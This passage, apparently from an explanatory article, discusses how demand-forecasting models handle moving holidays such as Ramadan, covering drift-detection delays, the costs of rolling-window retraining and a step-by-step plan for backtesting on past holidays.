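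Most of these systems also need data from the holiday before they can detect it. Wu and colleagues' system chooses among its stored examples by their accuracy on the previous batch of data. If each batch is a day, a one-day festival is over before the system can switch. SimReuse is meant to choose a model in advance, but one of its two methods for predicting the next stretch of data relies on it resembling the last, which is wrong when a holiday begins. A calendar removes the delay because software can use it to switch to the stored holiday model on the right date.

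### When retraining makes forecasts worse

Many companies regularly retrain their models on a rolling window of recent data, which helps when a change lasts. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested forecasts for 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne. Models trained only on the first few months performed poorly during the lockdowns, while models that updated continuously adapted well. The lockdowns lasted for months, and electricity use did not fully return to its earlier pattern after the first one.

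Ramadan is too short for updating the model on recent sales to work well. Suppose the lunch firm forecasts each day's sales as the average of the previous 28 days, and sales drop from 200 lunches a day to 50 during a 30-day fast. The forecast takes four weeks to fall to 50, and the errors add up to 2,175 lunches. After the fast, it takes another four weeks to return to 200, which adds another 2,175. The total error is 4,350 lunches, half of it in the month after the holiday. That is barely less than the 4,500 from ignoring Ramadan and forecasting 200 throughout.

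Less frequent retraining can be worse. If the firm retrains on the last day of Ramadan and keeps that model for 28 days, the model forecasts 50 lunches on every ordinary day, and its errors in that period alone total 4,200. Retraining after an alarm has the same risk, since data collected after an alarm in early Ramadan contain only fasting days.

A rolling window can also drop the last occurrence of a holiday. Even a one-year window is too short when two occurrences are 384 days apart, as the 2025 and 2026 dates were for both Lunar New Year and Diwali.

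Majidi and colleagues note that retraining on the full history can suit seasonal changes better than using a sliding window. But old data can be out of date, so a company may do better to estimate the general level of demand from recent ordinary days and the holiday effect from a permanent archive of data from past holidays. To keep low sales in Ramadan from lowering the following month's forecast, it can also pause automatic updates during the holiday or use a model with holiday inputs.

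Methods meant to retain old knowledge while learning from new data may not solve the problem. Prabowo and colleagues found that one such neural network, FSNet, worked well in Melbourne. But when Zhan and colleagues made models wait for the full outcome of each forecast before learning from it, FSNet had larger errors than a plain neural network on all eight datasets. A company should therefore test such a method with the delays it will have in practice.

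### Testing before the next holiday

A test on past holidays should cover the forecasting model, the drift detector and what staff will do if either fails. For Ramadan, a company could proceed as follows:

1. **Hold out whole occurrences.** Train the model on data from before Ramadan 2024 and forecast that Ramadan and the two weeks after it. Then add the 2024 data and repeat the test for 2025, and again for 2026. No day of the Ramadan being tested should influence the training or the choice of settings.
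2. **Report holiday errors separately.** Give the error for each occurrence, and within it for the first week, the rest of the fast and the two weeks afterwards. An annual average can hide all of these. Compare them with the errors of a simple forecast that copies the last occurrence.
3. **Move the date by a day.** Repeat the forecast with the start of the fast a day early and then a day late, and do the same for Eid. The increase in error is the cost of a late change to the calendar.
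4. **Test the detector both ways.** Run it on past Ramadans in which nothing else went wrong and count the false alarms. Then reduce the recorded sales by 30% from the tenth day of the fast and count the days until it raises an alarm. For Chinese data, early 2020 provides a real break to test.
5. **Choose a fallback.** Decide in advance which error will trigger a review, who will carry it out and which forecast to use in the meantime.

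Tests on three occurrences of a holiday can reveal a serious fault but cannot give a precise error rate. If the errors were 5%, 6% and 19%, the company should report all three as well as the 10% average, and find out what happened in the third year.

Human review also needs rules, as PJM's mistaken holiday correction in December 2022 showed. Before changing a forecast, a reviewer should check the announced dates, the weather and recent errors separately, and record the reason. If the start of Ramadan is still uncertain, someone should be on duty that evening to choose between the forecasts for the possible dates.
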